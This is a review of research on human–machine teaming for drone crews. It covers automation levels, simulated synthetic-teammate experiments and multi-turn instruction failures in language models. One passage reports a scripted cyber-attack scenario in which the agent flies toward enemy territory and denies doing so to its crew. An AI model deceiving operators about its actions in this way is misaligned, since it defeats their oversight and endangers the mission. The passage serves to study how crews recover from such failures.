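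Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, apply levels separately to four functions. For a reconnaissance drone, these might look as follows:

| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The operator aims the camera | The agent chooses where to look |
| Analysing information | The operator compares photographs | The agent identifies a truck that has moved |
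| Choosing an action | The operator picks the next target | The agent picks it |
| Carrying out the action | The operator flies the aircraft | The agent flies it |

A drone can fly itself while the operator chooses every target. A single level of autonomy for the whole aircraft would not show that division of work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A division of control can fail even if each party gets the work it does best. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, explains why. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

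People cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. An operator also cannot check every decision in real time if the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than the operator can, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

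Taking over is harder still, for several reasons:

- Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the fine adjustment of timing and force.
- People recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results.
- Decisions depend on a sense of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it.
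- The operator usually takes over because something is wrong, and so needs more skill and less workload than usual.

If a fault occurs after a drone has flown itself for two hours, the operator watching it may have to take control within seconds, out of practice and with little idea of what led to the fault.

Training is the natural remedy. Bainbridge recommends some manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. But designers cannot simulate unforeseen faults, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Some systems can avoid a takeover. A machine should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap, and a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to an aircraft than to a warehouse robot that can safely stop. It also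 applies less to operators who intervene often. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

Fitts's report had already raised part of this concern. De Winter and Dodou quote its advice to use "great caution" before assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over from them. The report also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their manual skill.

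### The dispute over levels

Critics object that lists of human and machine strengths, and levels of automation, treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A designer who asks only who does what will miss those changes, so Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and automation can get along together.

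In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue that levels of autonomy imply that very different kinds of work are equivalent, and that it is not always clear which of two arrangements is "higher". They add that the levels encourage designers to treat simultaneous activities as a sequence and leave out how people and machines might help each other. They also argue that automation meant to free the operator can instead create new mental work, often at a bad time.

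Bradshaw and colleagues also separate two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (how well a machine can manage alone) and self-directedness (how much freedom it has). NASA let the early Mars rovers do less by themselves than they were able to, because a mistake would have been so expensive. A machine with more freedom than ability has the opposite problem, and a single level of autonomy does not distinguish the two cases.

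The critics have some support from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense and recommended in 2012 that the department abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes Fitts's approach more broadly for trying to make people perform as reliably as the machines they were compared with.

Some of this criticism is aimed at a view that is not part of the main scheme. Parasuraman and colleagues state in their abstract that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. They ask designers to judge a level by its effects on the operator, including workload, situation awareness and loss of skill. The Defense Science Board complained that people often misread Sheridan's levels as meaning that a vehicle operates at one level throughout.

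In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats the level of automation as one of several design choices. Designers set it separately for functions such as guidance and targeting, and it can change over time. This addresses the complaint about a single level per vehicle but not Dekker and Woods's objection, because a change in one function may still alter the operator's work in another.

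David Kaber's position partly overlaps with that of the critics of levels of automation. Two of those critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, agree with much of his assessment of the evidence. By their account, Kaber thinks models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and he wants research to move from artificial tasks to real operating environments. But Kaber would broaden the models, whereas Dekker and Woods would stop allocating functions by comparing people with machines. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

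De Winter and Dodou object to the critics that a designer eventually has to decide whether to automate a function, and that theories of partnership give no explicit answer and are hard to prove wrong. Coactive design partly answers the first objection. Designers who use it break a job into small tasks and record, for each one, whether a team member can do it alone and whether another member could make it possible, more reliable or more efficient. For the photograph, they might record that the agent can fly the aircraft alone but that the camera operator can make its choice of altitude more reliable. They then work out what the agent and the operator must show each other.

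Levels of autonomy are a convenient way to describe what a machine may do without permission, but it is a mistake to infer from a level how well the team will perform. Experimenters can reasonably use levels to describe what they changed, provided they also measure how the operator's work changed.

### How one barrier makes another worse

Giving an agent more freedom can reduce the operator's work, but it also leaves more to explain. An operator who approves every action learns about each one before it happens. If the agent acts first, the operator has to find out afterwards what it did and guess what it will do next. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the general pattern with a guide dog, which solves a blind person's navigation problem but gives that person the new task of controlling where the dog goes.

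Explanations take time and attention. Suppose a pilot agent makes four decisions a minute that affect the camera operator, and each explanation takes ten seconds to read. The operator would spend 40 seconds of every minute reading and have 20 left for the camera. A second drone would require 80 seconds of reading a minute, which is impossible. A formula for how many vehicles one person can handle starts from the same limit on the operator's time. The agent could cut the reading time to three seconds per message by stating only the new altitude, but the operator would then know less about why it changed and be less likely to notice a mistake.

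The agent may also have to give up some performance. Bainbridge notes that an operator can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that the operator can follow. These may not be the most efficient.

Control also affects language. An operator who has not followed the flight shares less common ground with the agent, so a short phrase such as "the same route as before" is more likely to be misunderstood. In a sudden handover, the operator and agent have a lot to tell each other and little time.

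Predictable behavior and visual displays can reduce the need for explanation. An agent that always descends to 2,000 feet before a target does not need to tell its teammates each time, although it also cannot choose a better altitude for an unusual target. A map of the planned route may be quicker to understand than a sentence describing it. The theories therefore imply that more autonomy helps a team only if its benefits outweigh the extra coordination it requires.

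### Predictions that experiments can test

If Clark and Brennan are right, an agent that describes a target in its own words should make fewer errors on ambiguous orders than one that just acknowledges the orders or repeats them word for word. For coordinates, exact repetition should work just as well. The advantage of rewording should shrink when the operator can see where the agent is heading. If orders are rarely ambiguous, the extra messages should only slow the team down.

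The theory of understanding predicts that advance notice of an agent's next action will help most when the operator has to prepare for that action. A test should keep the agent's skill constant and compare closely linked tasks with separate ones. If the notice helps equally in both, something other than better coordination probably explains the benefit. Adding more information should eventually reduce performance, and sooner under time pressure.

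If Bainbridge is right, more automation will improve routine performance but make recovery worse when the automation fails. The gap between routine performance and recovery should grow with the time since the operator last had control and shrink with regular practice. Read literally, the Fitts list implies that automating whatever the machine does better will simply improve performance. Dekker and Woods would expect new errors elsewhere in the operator's work, so an experiment that measures only the automated function cannot show which prediction is right.

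The barriers should also interact. Showing an agent's intentions should help more when the agent has more freedom, as long as the operator has time to look. An experiment to test this has to vary the agent's freedom, the information on display and the time available together. Varying only one of them could make a display look useless when the operator had no time to read it.

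## Experiments with a machine crew member that exchanges messages

The most detailed experiments on how messages limit teams of humans and machines used a simulated drone crew in Arizona and were funded by the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. Cooke and colleagues ran three experiments there between 2011 and 2016. The first two used only human crews, to test how typing affects a crew and how people behave when they think their pilot is a machine. In the third, the Air Force's pilot agent joined the crew. Later experiments replaced the agent with a hidden person who made mistakes on purpose.

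At each target, the crew has to inform, negotiate and give feedback, in that order, while the drone keeps moving. If the crew starts negotiating late, the drone may pass the target before it reaches an altitude that suits the camera.

Typing can change the coordination score, which is the time from information to feedback divided by the time from negotiation to feedback. Suppose a crew talking over an intercom passes on the waypoint at 0 seconds, starts to negotiate at 40 and confirms the photograph at 60. Its score is 60/20, or 3. If the same crew types instead, and needs two more messages after negotiation begins, each of which goes unread for 10 seconds, the feedback comes at 80 seconds and the score falls to 80/40, or 2. The crew does everything in the right order both times, but it spends a larger share of its time negotiating when it types.

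### Speech and text

Cooke and colleagues switched the simulator from an intercom to text because the agent could handle text better than speech, and because military command centres were increasingly using text. To learn what crews would lose by the change, they compared ten crews that used text with ten that used the intercom.

The text system was clumsy. A light showed that a message had arrived, and the recipient had to hold down a key to read it. To reply, people typed the message, chose the recipients with other keys and pressed another key to send it. Messages went unread for 10.5 seconds on average, whereas people heard speech at once.

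The crews that talked had higher scores on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.46). If speech and text were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time. With ten crews per group, the experiment could detect only a large effect, so text may still lower mission scores. Crews that typed had significantly lower coordination scores, as in the example above. They also kept a steadier rhythm from one target to the next.

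Among the crews that typed, shorter delays were associated with higher mission scores. This fits the theory that delay makes it harder to establish common ground, but the evidence is weak. The analysis appears to count four missions by each of ten crews as 40 separate results, and all the crews were improving over those missions. With practice, crews may read their messages sooner and photograph more targets without one causing the other.

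### Telling crews that a human pilot is a machine

In the second experiment, every crew's pilot was an ordinary participant in another room. The researchers told ten crews that the pilot was a person at another site and ten that it was a synthetic agent. This is a better controlled test of the effect of that belief than Qin and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, where an expert with different equipment played the AI.

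The belief made almost no difference to the mission score, which averaged 259 with a "human" pilot and 256 with a "synthetic" one (*p* = 0.94). The experimenters' ratings of teamwork and the number of messages did not differ significantly either. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), an early account of the study, reported a preliminary impression that crewmates ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely. The final message counts do not measure terseness, but they do not support the impression that crewmates ignored the agent, because crews with a "synthetic" pilot sent slightly more messages (109 per mission against 102).

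People liked the pilot better when they thought it was a machine. They were more likely to call it a good team member and to want it again, and they reported less workload by the last mission. They also gave it more suggestions, 696 in total compared with 511, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a need to control automation. But neither the overall difference nor its variation between missions was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

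*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, a later review by the same group, emphasizes the harm more. It reports that crews who believed they had a synthetic pilot planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. Both accounts can be right, because Cooke and colleagues left the target-level scores out of their 2016 results.

In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke say the comparison crews believed they had a remote human pilot. The review adds that these crews had met their pilot while signing consent forms. If so, they differed from the other crews both in what they believed and in having seen the pilot's face.

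It is also unclear how many participants believed that the pilot was synthetic. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% of those with a "synthetic" pilot said yes. The question was leading, so the true figure may be much lower. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that believing the pilot is synthetic is enough to harm a drone crew's performance much.

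### The agent, a novice and an expert as pilot

The main experiment had 30 crews. The pilot was the agent in ten crews, a novice recruited like the other participants in another ten, and the scripted expert in the remaining ten. The 70 participants were students, 60 of them men, and each crew flew five missions in a day. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later presented the comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

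Before the experiment, the researchers rehearsed with the agent and found that it could not understand the range of English people would use. They were eager to study teamwork, so they gave its crewmates written instructions instead of improving its comprehension further. The navigator's model message had five short sentences, covering the waypoint's name, its type, the airspeed and altitude restrictions, and the radius within which a photograph would count. The camera operator had similar model messages for asking the pilot to climb, slow down or go back.

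The instructions also explained what to avoid:

- **Abbreviations:** "A" could mean airspeed or altitude, and "R" could mean radius or restriction.
- **Misspellings:** the agent would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area, partly because it looks like "here".
- **Split messages:** if the navigator named the next waypoint in one message and its restrictions in another, a request from the camera operator might arrive in between. The agent could then apply an altitude meant for the current target to the next one.

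The results, averaged over the missions, were as follows:

| | Agent as pilot | Novice as pilot | Expert as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency per target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's individual score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
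| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with an expert pilot had by far the best mission scores. Crews with the agent scored 44 points more than crews with a novice, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.18), so the experiment does not show that the agent was better than a novice.

The agent's crews did significantly worse at the targets than both kinds of human crew, losing 46 more points per target than the novices' crews. Under the scoring rules, that difference could mean 46 extra seconds at every target, or one more failed photograph at about every fourth target.

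The odds that a crew would overcome a surprise (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the agent. Crews with the agent overcame fewer surprises than crews with a novice, but again the difference was not significant.

Cooke and colleagues report that the mission scores of crews with the agent fell between the first mission and the fifth, while expert crews improved between the first and the fourth. The fifth mission had 20 targets instead of the usual 11 or 12, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how their scores changed over time, so the drop does not necessarily mean that people working with the agent failed to learn. But the agent's own score got worse over the first four missions while the novice pilots' improved, and that difference was significant.

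In four of its 50 missions, the agent stopped responding altogether, even though its crewmates' messages were timely and well formed. A real crew would have lost its pilot in those missions. Cooke and colleagues attributed the failures to technical difficulties, treated the four mission scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. The average of 293 therefore describes crews whose agent was working. Counting the four missions as zero would reduce it to roughly 270, which would not change the comparison with novices.

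### Language, timing or piloting

The agent averaged 889 with software partners, well above the novices' 765, so its 608 in the experiment points to trouble in working with people rather than in flying. The pilot's score drops for alarms, warnings, straying off course and visiting waypoints in the wrong order, so even a pilot that flies perfectly will lose points if it misreads the next waypoint. The agent's scores also varied about three times as much as the novices', so its average probably combines some good missions with some very bad ones. Software faults may account for part of the drop.

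It is harder to say how much language contributed. The written instructions removed much of the ambiguity, so the experiment cannot show how well the agent would have handled ordinary English. They also shifted the burden of communication to the people, who had to write five full sentences where an experienced crew might have used a few abbreviations. Requests were repeated more often with the agent, but still less than once per mission. That count would miss any message the agent misread without asking about it.

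The best evidence that timing matters comes from the crews with an expert pilot. Their navigators and camera operators were as inexperienced as those in the other crews and used the same text system, but the expert made sure that crew members shared information when someone needed it. Their mission scores were 149 points higher than the novices' crews' scores. The expert was also a better pilot than the novices, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

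Timing matters partly because volunteering information saves a message. If the pilot announces the altitude (pushing), the camera operator does not have to ask for it (pulling) and could have it before needing it. With the delay measured in the first experiment, a question and its answer would each wait about 10 seconds to be read. The camera operator would get the altitude at least 21 seconds after asking, not counting the time the pilot took to type it.

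Cooke and colleagues report that crews with the agent did more pulling (asking for information) than pushing (sending it unasked), but their counts do not support this very well. The agent's crews made about 15 status updates per mission and only about six inquiries about what others were doing. Inquiries per mission fell from 14 to seven in the novices' crews and from 18 to 13 in the expert crews. The agent's crews therefore asked and told each other less than the other crews did. Unlike the human crews, which learned to manage with fewer questions, they hardly changed their pattern. The 2019 review also states that all-human crews did more pushing and more pulling, and that pushing was associated with higher scores.

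*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* describes the agent's crews as rigid, the novices' as unstable and the experts' as somewhere in between. Demir, McNeese and Cooke based this on how predictably the three members' messages recurred from minute to minute. In one example crew of each kind, 52% of the recurrences in the agent's crew belonged to longer repeated sequences, compared with 34% in the novice's crew and 47% in the expert's. But in the agent's crew, high predictability tended to come from periods when all three members were silent, so the label "rigid" may reflect how little the crew communicated.

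The same review gives a simpler explanation, that the agent identified what information it needed but did not identify in time what its crewmates needed.

Poor timing has the strongest support of the three explanations. The expert crews' results point to it, while the written instructions mostly obscure the harm from language, and the agent flew well with software partners. But no experiment in this series improved the agent's timing while leaving its language and flying unchanged, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

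### When a display or the agent fails

The next experiments tested how crews handled failures. A trained experimenter secretly played the agent, using the real agent's restricted vocabulary, so that the researchers could schedule its failures. Twenty-two crews each flew ten missions over two days that were one or two weeks apart. From the second mission on, each mission included one automation failure, in which a crew member's display lost information, and one autonomy failure, in which the agent misbehaved. Crews usually had five to seven minutes to recover and take a good photograph.

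*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, by Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, describes three types of automation failure and three types of autonomy failure. The automation failures removed the camera operator's information about waypoints and distances, the pilot's altitude and airspeed, or the pilot's altitude and airspeed along with the time, distance and bearing to the target. The crew had to get the missing information from somebody who could still see it. In the autonomy failures, the agent kept asking for information it already had, left a target before the camera operator was ready, or applied the wrong settings after misunderstanding a message. The crew had to notice the error and keep sending the right instruction.

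According to the 2019 review, crews overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures as the missions went on. The last three missions all used the version of the autonomy failure in which the agent applied the wrong settings, so the decline may reflect the change in the kind of failure rather than crews getting worse at handling the agent.

Crews did badly in the simulated cyber-attack at the end of the last mission, when the agent flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so. McNeese, Demir and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that experimenters had shown the navigator the dangerous waypoint during training and told crews to raise the alarm if the aircraft headed for it. That warning, given a week or more earlier, was evidently not enough when the agent's messages contradicted the map.

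In the more successful of two crews on that last mission, all three members sent more messages during every failure, and the crew overcame them all, including the attack. The other crew communicated more during the display failure and recovered from it. But its navigator sent nothing during the agent's failure, and its camera operator either missed the attack or did not realise what the others needed. The researchers picked these crews to illustrate a contrast, so they do not show how common either pattern was.

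In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) looked for such patterns across all 22 crews. Crews with stable, persistent communication tended to recover better from the agent's failures, but those with overly stable communication tended to recover less well from display failures. That makes sense, because a crew corrects the agent by repeating itself but gets around a broken display by asking someone it would not normally ask. Communication patterns accounted for 28% of the variation in recovery from the agent's failures and 11% for display failures.

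These figures are exploratory because Demir and colleagues treated repeated measurements from the same people and crews as independent, and chose their statistical models by a stepwise search, which tends to find patterns that do not appear in new data. The finding on persistence also results partly from the experiment's design, since the hidden pilot's script made the agent recover when people kept repeating the correct information. A real agent that has misread a message may keep misreading it the same way when it is repeated.

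McNeese and colleagues found that trust in the agent fell between the first day and the second in crews at every level of performance, and was lowest in the worst-performing crews. People may trust an agent less after it has performed poorly, but low trust could also make a crew perform badly, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Low- and medium-performing crews also trusted their human crewmates less, so some of the distrust may reflect a poor experience overall.

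Grimm and colleagues measured how quickly crews reorganised after a failure. Every second, they recorded 39 signals from the messages, the controls and the aircraft, and calculated how varied the combinations were over a moving two-minute window. Behaviour was more varied during failures than in routine flight. The time crews took to reach the peak of this change was linked to how efficiently they photographed targets, both in this experiment and in the training experiment described below. Links with the overall mission score were less consistent. The analysis of the first experiment involved 192 correlations, of which about ten would pass the 5% threshold by chance, so the pattern across both experiments is stronger evidence than any single result.

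### Training crews for failures

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a little training could help crews recover from failures. They had compared the three best and three worst crews in an earlier failure study. Recovering from display failures seemed to depend on sharing information promptly, while recovering from the agent's failures seemed to depend on persisting with the agent. They designed one kind of training for each type of failure and tried both on 30 new crews, again with a hidden person as the pilot.

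Ten crews received coordination training. During a single 40-minute practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds before sending or requesting important information, compared with 60 seconds for the other crews. Nobody told the participants to copy this, although their slides encouraged them to share essential information. Another ten crews received trust training. Their slides described the agent as unfinished and prone to mistakes, and in the practice mission it was slow to reply so that a researcher could prompt them to resend the message. The last ten crews had only the basic training.

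All the crews then flew five missions with failures in the last four. Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with display failures and trust training to help with the agent's failures. Neither prediction held:

| | Coordination training | Trust training |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from display failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Recovery from the agent's failures | Better than basic training | No significant difference |
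| Efficiency per target | Better than basic training | No significant difference |
| Pushing relative to pulling | Higher than both other groups | No significant difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference from basic training | Higher than both other groups |

The coordination training comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. The pilot's language and flying stayed the same, but crews volunteered more information and worked faster at the targets in the missions after a practice mission with a faster rhythm. Johnson and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that one member's rhythm spreads to the rest of the crew. The slides also differed between the groups and may have contributed.

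The better recovery from the agent's failures is a less certain finding. Each crew met only three such failures, one of them a cyber-attack, so each group of ten crews faced about 30. The researchers had not predicted the benefit and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result is promising and should be repeated with more crews.

Coordination training practised only the routine exchanges, which is probably why it did not help with display failures. When a display failed, the crew had to get its information another way, for instance by passing a message through a third person. Training that disrupts the routine had already helped all-human crews, and the researchers suggest it might prepare people better for such failures.

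Trust training kept people's trust from falling on the single question about trusting the pilot, but a longer questionnaire about the agent's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant effect. Even a real effect on trust might not have mattered here, because nobody else could fly the aircraft. When the agent failed, the crew could only keep trying or give up, however much they trusted it. Knowing when to distrust an agent should be more useful to an operator who can take over or ignore its advice.

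Steady trust also may not have been the right outcome. The agent failed repeatedly, so a crew that lost some trust in it may simply have noticed the failures. Crews with coordination training reported less trust at the end than those with trust training, but only the coordination-trained crews did significantly better than the basic group when the agent failed.

### What student crews and hidden pilots cannot show

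Most of the participants were students who had learned the job that morning. They had no flying careers and no stake in the work beyond their pay of $10 an hour. Military crews already use fixed phrases and standard procedures, so they might find the agent's message templates less of a burden, but they might also have stronger habits that the agent would disrupt. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger, or whether the gap between an agent and a human pilot would shrink after months of working together.

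Hidden pilots can fail only in ways that the researchers have thought of, and they recover when the script allows it. The real agent stopped answering for the rest of a mission four times, a failure that researchers would be unlikely to script. Hidden pilots are therefore useful for studying how people respond to a particular mistake, but not for finding out which mistakes a machine will make or how often.

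Current language models, unlike the agent in these experiments, can read a misspelled waypoint or an abbreviated restriction without a template, so the agent's trouble with such messages is a poor guide to what a crew would face today. The results on timing may stay relevant for longer because they do not depend on a small vocabulary. Crews with novice pilots, who were fluent in English, did no better on the mission score than crews with the agent, while crews with expert pilots, who used the same language and text system, did much better.

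## Experiments with language models as the interface

An agent that can read ordinary English without templates can still fail to act as the operator intends. It may mishear speech in noise, guess wrongly at details the operator left out, lose track of an order as the conversation goes on, or speak and ask questions at the wrong time. Most recent experiments on these problems use office tasks and simulated users, so they show more about how models handle instructions than about how people and vehicles work together.

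### Orders that arrive in pieces

Language models do much worse when an instruction reaches them over several messages instead of one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into single facts. One was an arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user asks how long he needs, then supplies one fact per message. After each message, the tested model can answer or ask a question.

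The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The tasks were writing code and database queries, doing arithmetic, captioning tables, summarizing, and making function calls, which are the commands a model uses to operate other software. Scores were on average 39% lower when the models received the facts for a task one at a time instead of all at once. When the researchers put the same reworded facts back into one message, as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

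Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. The gap was still about 30 points in the two models tested without deliberate randomness in their choice of words. An operator could therefore give the same order twice, split into the same pieces, and see it succeed only once.

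Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that solution even when later facts contradicted it. The problem occurred with as few as two messages.

Newer models have improved unevenly. Laban's team retested the task with models from GPT-5 onward, and by February 2026 the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reused some of the tasks in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, as did Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. The table gives the percentage of tasks that models got right, first with the whole instruction in one message and then with it split across several.

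| Test and date | Model | Function calls | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 → 36 | 97 → 68 |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 90 → 36 | 83 → 39 |
| Chen and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 → 41 | 96 → 93 |
| Chen and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 51 | 97 → 88 |

The procedures vary somewhat, so small differences between rows mean little. But by September 2026, the loss on code had nearly disappeared in some models, while the loss on function calls, the task most like commanding a machine, was still more than 40 points.

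Part of that loss may come from the scoring. The function-call tasks often need several calls, but Chen and colleagues score only the last message. A model that made the first call in an earlier message and only the second call in the last one would fail, although both calls might have gone through in a real system. Half of the eight models are small open ones with at most 27 billion parameters, and stronger models now exist than any of the eight.

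### Whether the model or the user is at fault

Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, and argue that larger models or better training alone cannot fix it. The simulated users never correct a wrong assumption, so the model may take their silence for agreement. The researchers added a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one clear request before the first model acts on it. This raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% when the instruction came in one message. (They report 92.7% for that last figure, but their four task scores average 91.1%.)

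The mediator's success suggests that the model could do the tasks but had trouble working out what the user wanted. Training could still help, because by the end of each test conversation the model has received every fact it needs, and a better model could in principle put them together. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a split instruction as they would answer the complete one, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Whether this carries over to orders unlike those in the training data is a separate question.

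A model's own earlier replies can also make its later ones worse. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) replayed 2,973 finished conversations after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.55 to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1. But scores on function calls rose by 0.22, and scores on code fell by 0.13, perhaps because it helps to have an earlier draft when writing code.

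This result creates a conflict for designers because an operator needs a reply that shows how the agent understood the order, but the agent may carry out the order better if it does not reread that reply. Designers could show the operator the full reply but give the model only the operator's messages and the current state of the vehicle.

### Orders that the operator takes back

Operators also change their minds, which the first experiments left out. Chen and colleagues tested this with 414 tasks, each in several versions. In one task, a user wants the total price of four bags, which is $300. Partway through, the user suggests buying two instead, then either accepts the change, making the answer $150, or rejects it. In a control version, the user asks two clarifying questions that change nothing.

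| What happens during the conversation | Average score, eight models, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% |
| Task in pieces, no interruption | 55.4% |
| Two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| A change, proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| A change, proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Scores fell by eight points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it, although a rejected change should have no effect. About half of that drop also appeared after the harmless questions, so extra conversation explains some of it. But many of the new errors contained the rejected detail, which suggests that models sometimes treat whatever the user has mentioned as an order. The average was 84.2% even when the task, the proposal and the rejection were all in one message.

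If a drone operator types "go down to 1,000 feet" and then "no, stay at 2,000", the drone could still descend several minutes later, when another message prompts the agent to revise its plan. Chen and colleagues trained four models to follow only the instructions still in force, which raised their average accuracy by almost 11 points but did not eliminate such errors.

### Asking before acting

A model that asked about missing details would need to guess less. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how often users and models ask for clarification in logs from two chat services, and compared the logs with conversations in which a person played the assistant. In the logs, users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages, three times as often as the models did.

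That comparison makes the models look worse than it should, because it compares users with assistants. The people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, the same rate as the models. The rate at which users had to correct a misunderstanding is more informative. They did so in 18% of their messages to models but only 3% of their messages to people, although the tasks differed, so the models may have faced vaguer requests. Problems also tended to continue. In one of the logs, 12% of users' first messages showed that an earlier request had gone wrong, but after such a message, the next one also showed this 30% of the time.

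Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which called for a question. Models responded properly to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but took suitable initiative on only 2% of the others. Adding a small program that predicted trouble and then prompted the model to ask raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 25% without the program. Models could evidently ask questions, but rarely did so unprompted.

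These scores are from March 2025, mostly from models released in 2024, and newer models may ask more often. The test also depends on the same kind of prediction program, which was only modestly better than chance at predicting trouble from the request alone (0.61, where 0.5 is chance). The researchers kept only the cases it got right, so the test probably leaves out many borderline ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that early guessing is sensible because users usually want a provisional answer and can correct it. This is reasonable for a paragraph of text, which is easy to discard. But a drone that acts on a wrong guess uses fuel and may be in the wrong place when something happens.

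The US Army Research Laboratory studied spoken orders to robots before language models could handle them. In Wizard of Oz studies in the late 2010s, participants spoke to a ground robot at another location. One hidden experimenter interpreted their orders, asked for clarification when needed and passed a simpler instruction to a second, who drove the robot. The first experimenter's role resembles that of a mediator between the user and the model that acts, except that this mediator was a person and could also ask questions.

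### "Keep an eye on the bridge"

Suppose an operator types "Keep an eye on the bridge" to a drone that can reach two bridges. To turn those words into a flight plan, the agent has to make at least seven choices that the operator did not mention:

| Hidden choice | Reasonable default | Risk if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge? | The southern one, now on the operator's screen | The drone watches the wrong place |
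| What to watch for? | Vehicles crossing | People working under the bridge go unnoticed |
| From what height? | 2,000 feet | The picture lacks detail |
| Continuously or in passes? | Continuously | Another target goes unwatched |
| Until when? | Until it needs the remaining fuel to return | The drone is unavailable for the next job |
| When to report? | At every vehicle | Messages swamp the operator on a busy road |
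| What if a vehicle crosses? | Stay at the bridge | The vehicle disappears |

Asking about all seven would be slower than flying the drone by hand. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that decision theory could guide when a model asks. In its simplest form, a question is worth asking when

$$p \times C > q$$

where *p* is the chance that the default is wrong, *C* is the cost of acting on it and *q* is the cost of asking. Say the operator needs 15 seconds to read and answer a question. If the height has a 20% chance of being wrong and takes 30 seconds to correct, the expected loss is 6 seconds, so the agent should just choose a height. If there is a 40% chance that the operator wants the drone to follow a vehicle, and losing one means a ten-minute search, the expected loss is 240 seconds, and the agent should ask.

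The choice of bridge is less obvious. If the agent has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong bridge, and a mistake means an eight-minute detour, the expected loss is 24 seconds, which is enough to justify a question. But if the agent marks the southern bridge on the operator's map and the operator notices a mistake within 20 seconds, the expected loss falls to one second. A good agent could therefore mark the bridge and the circling route, and write: "Watching the south bridge from 2,000 feet and reporting each vehicle. If one crosses, should I follow it or stay?"

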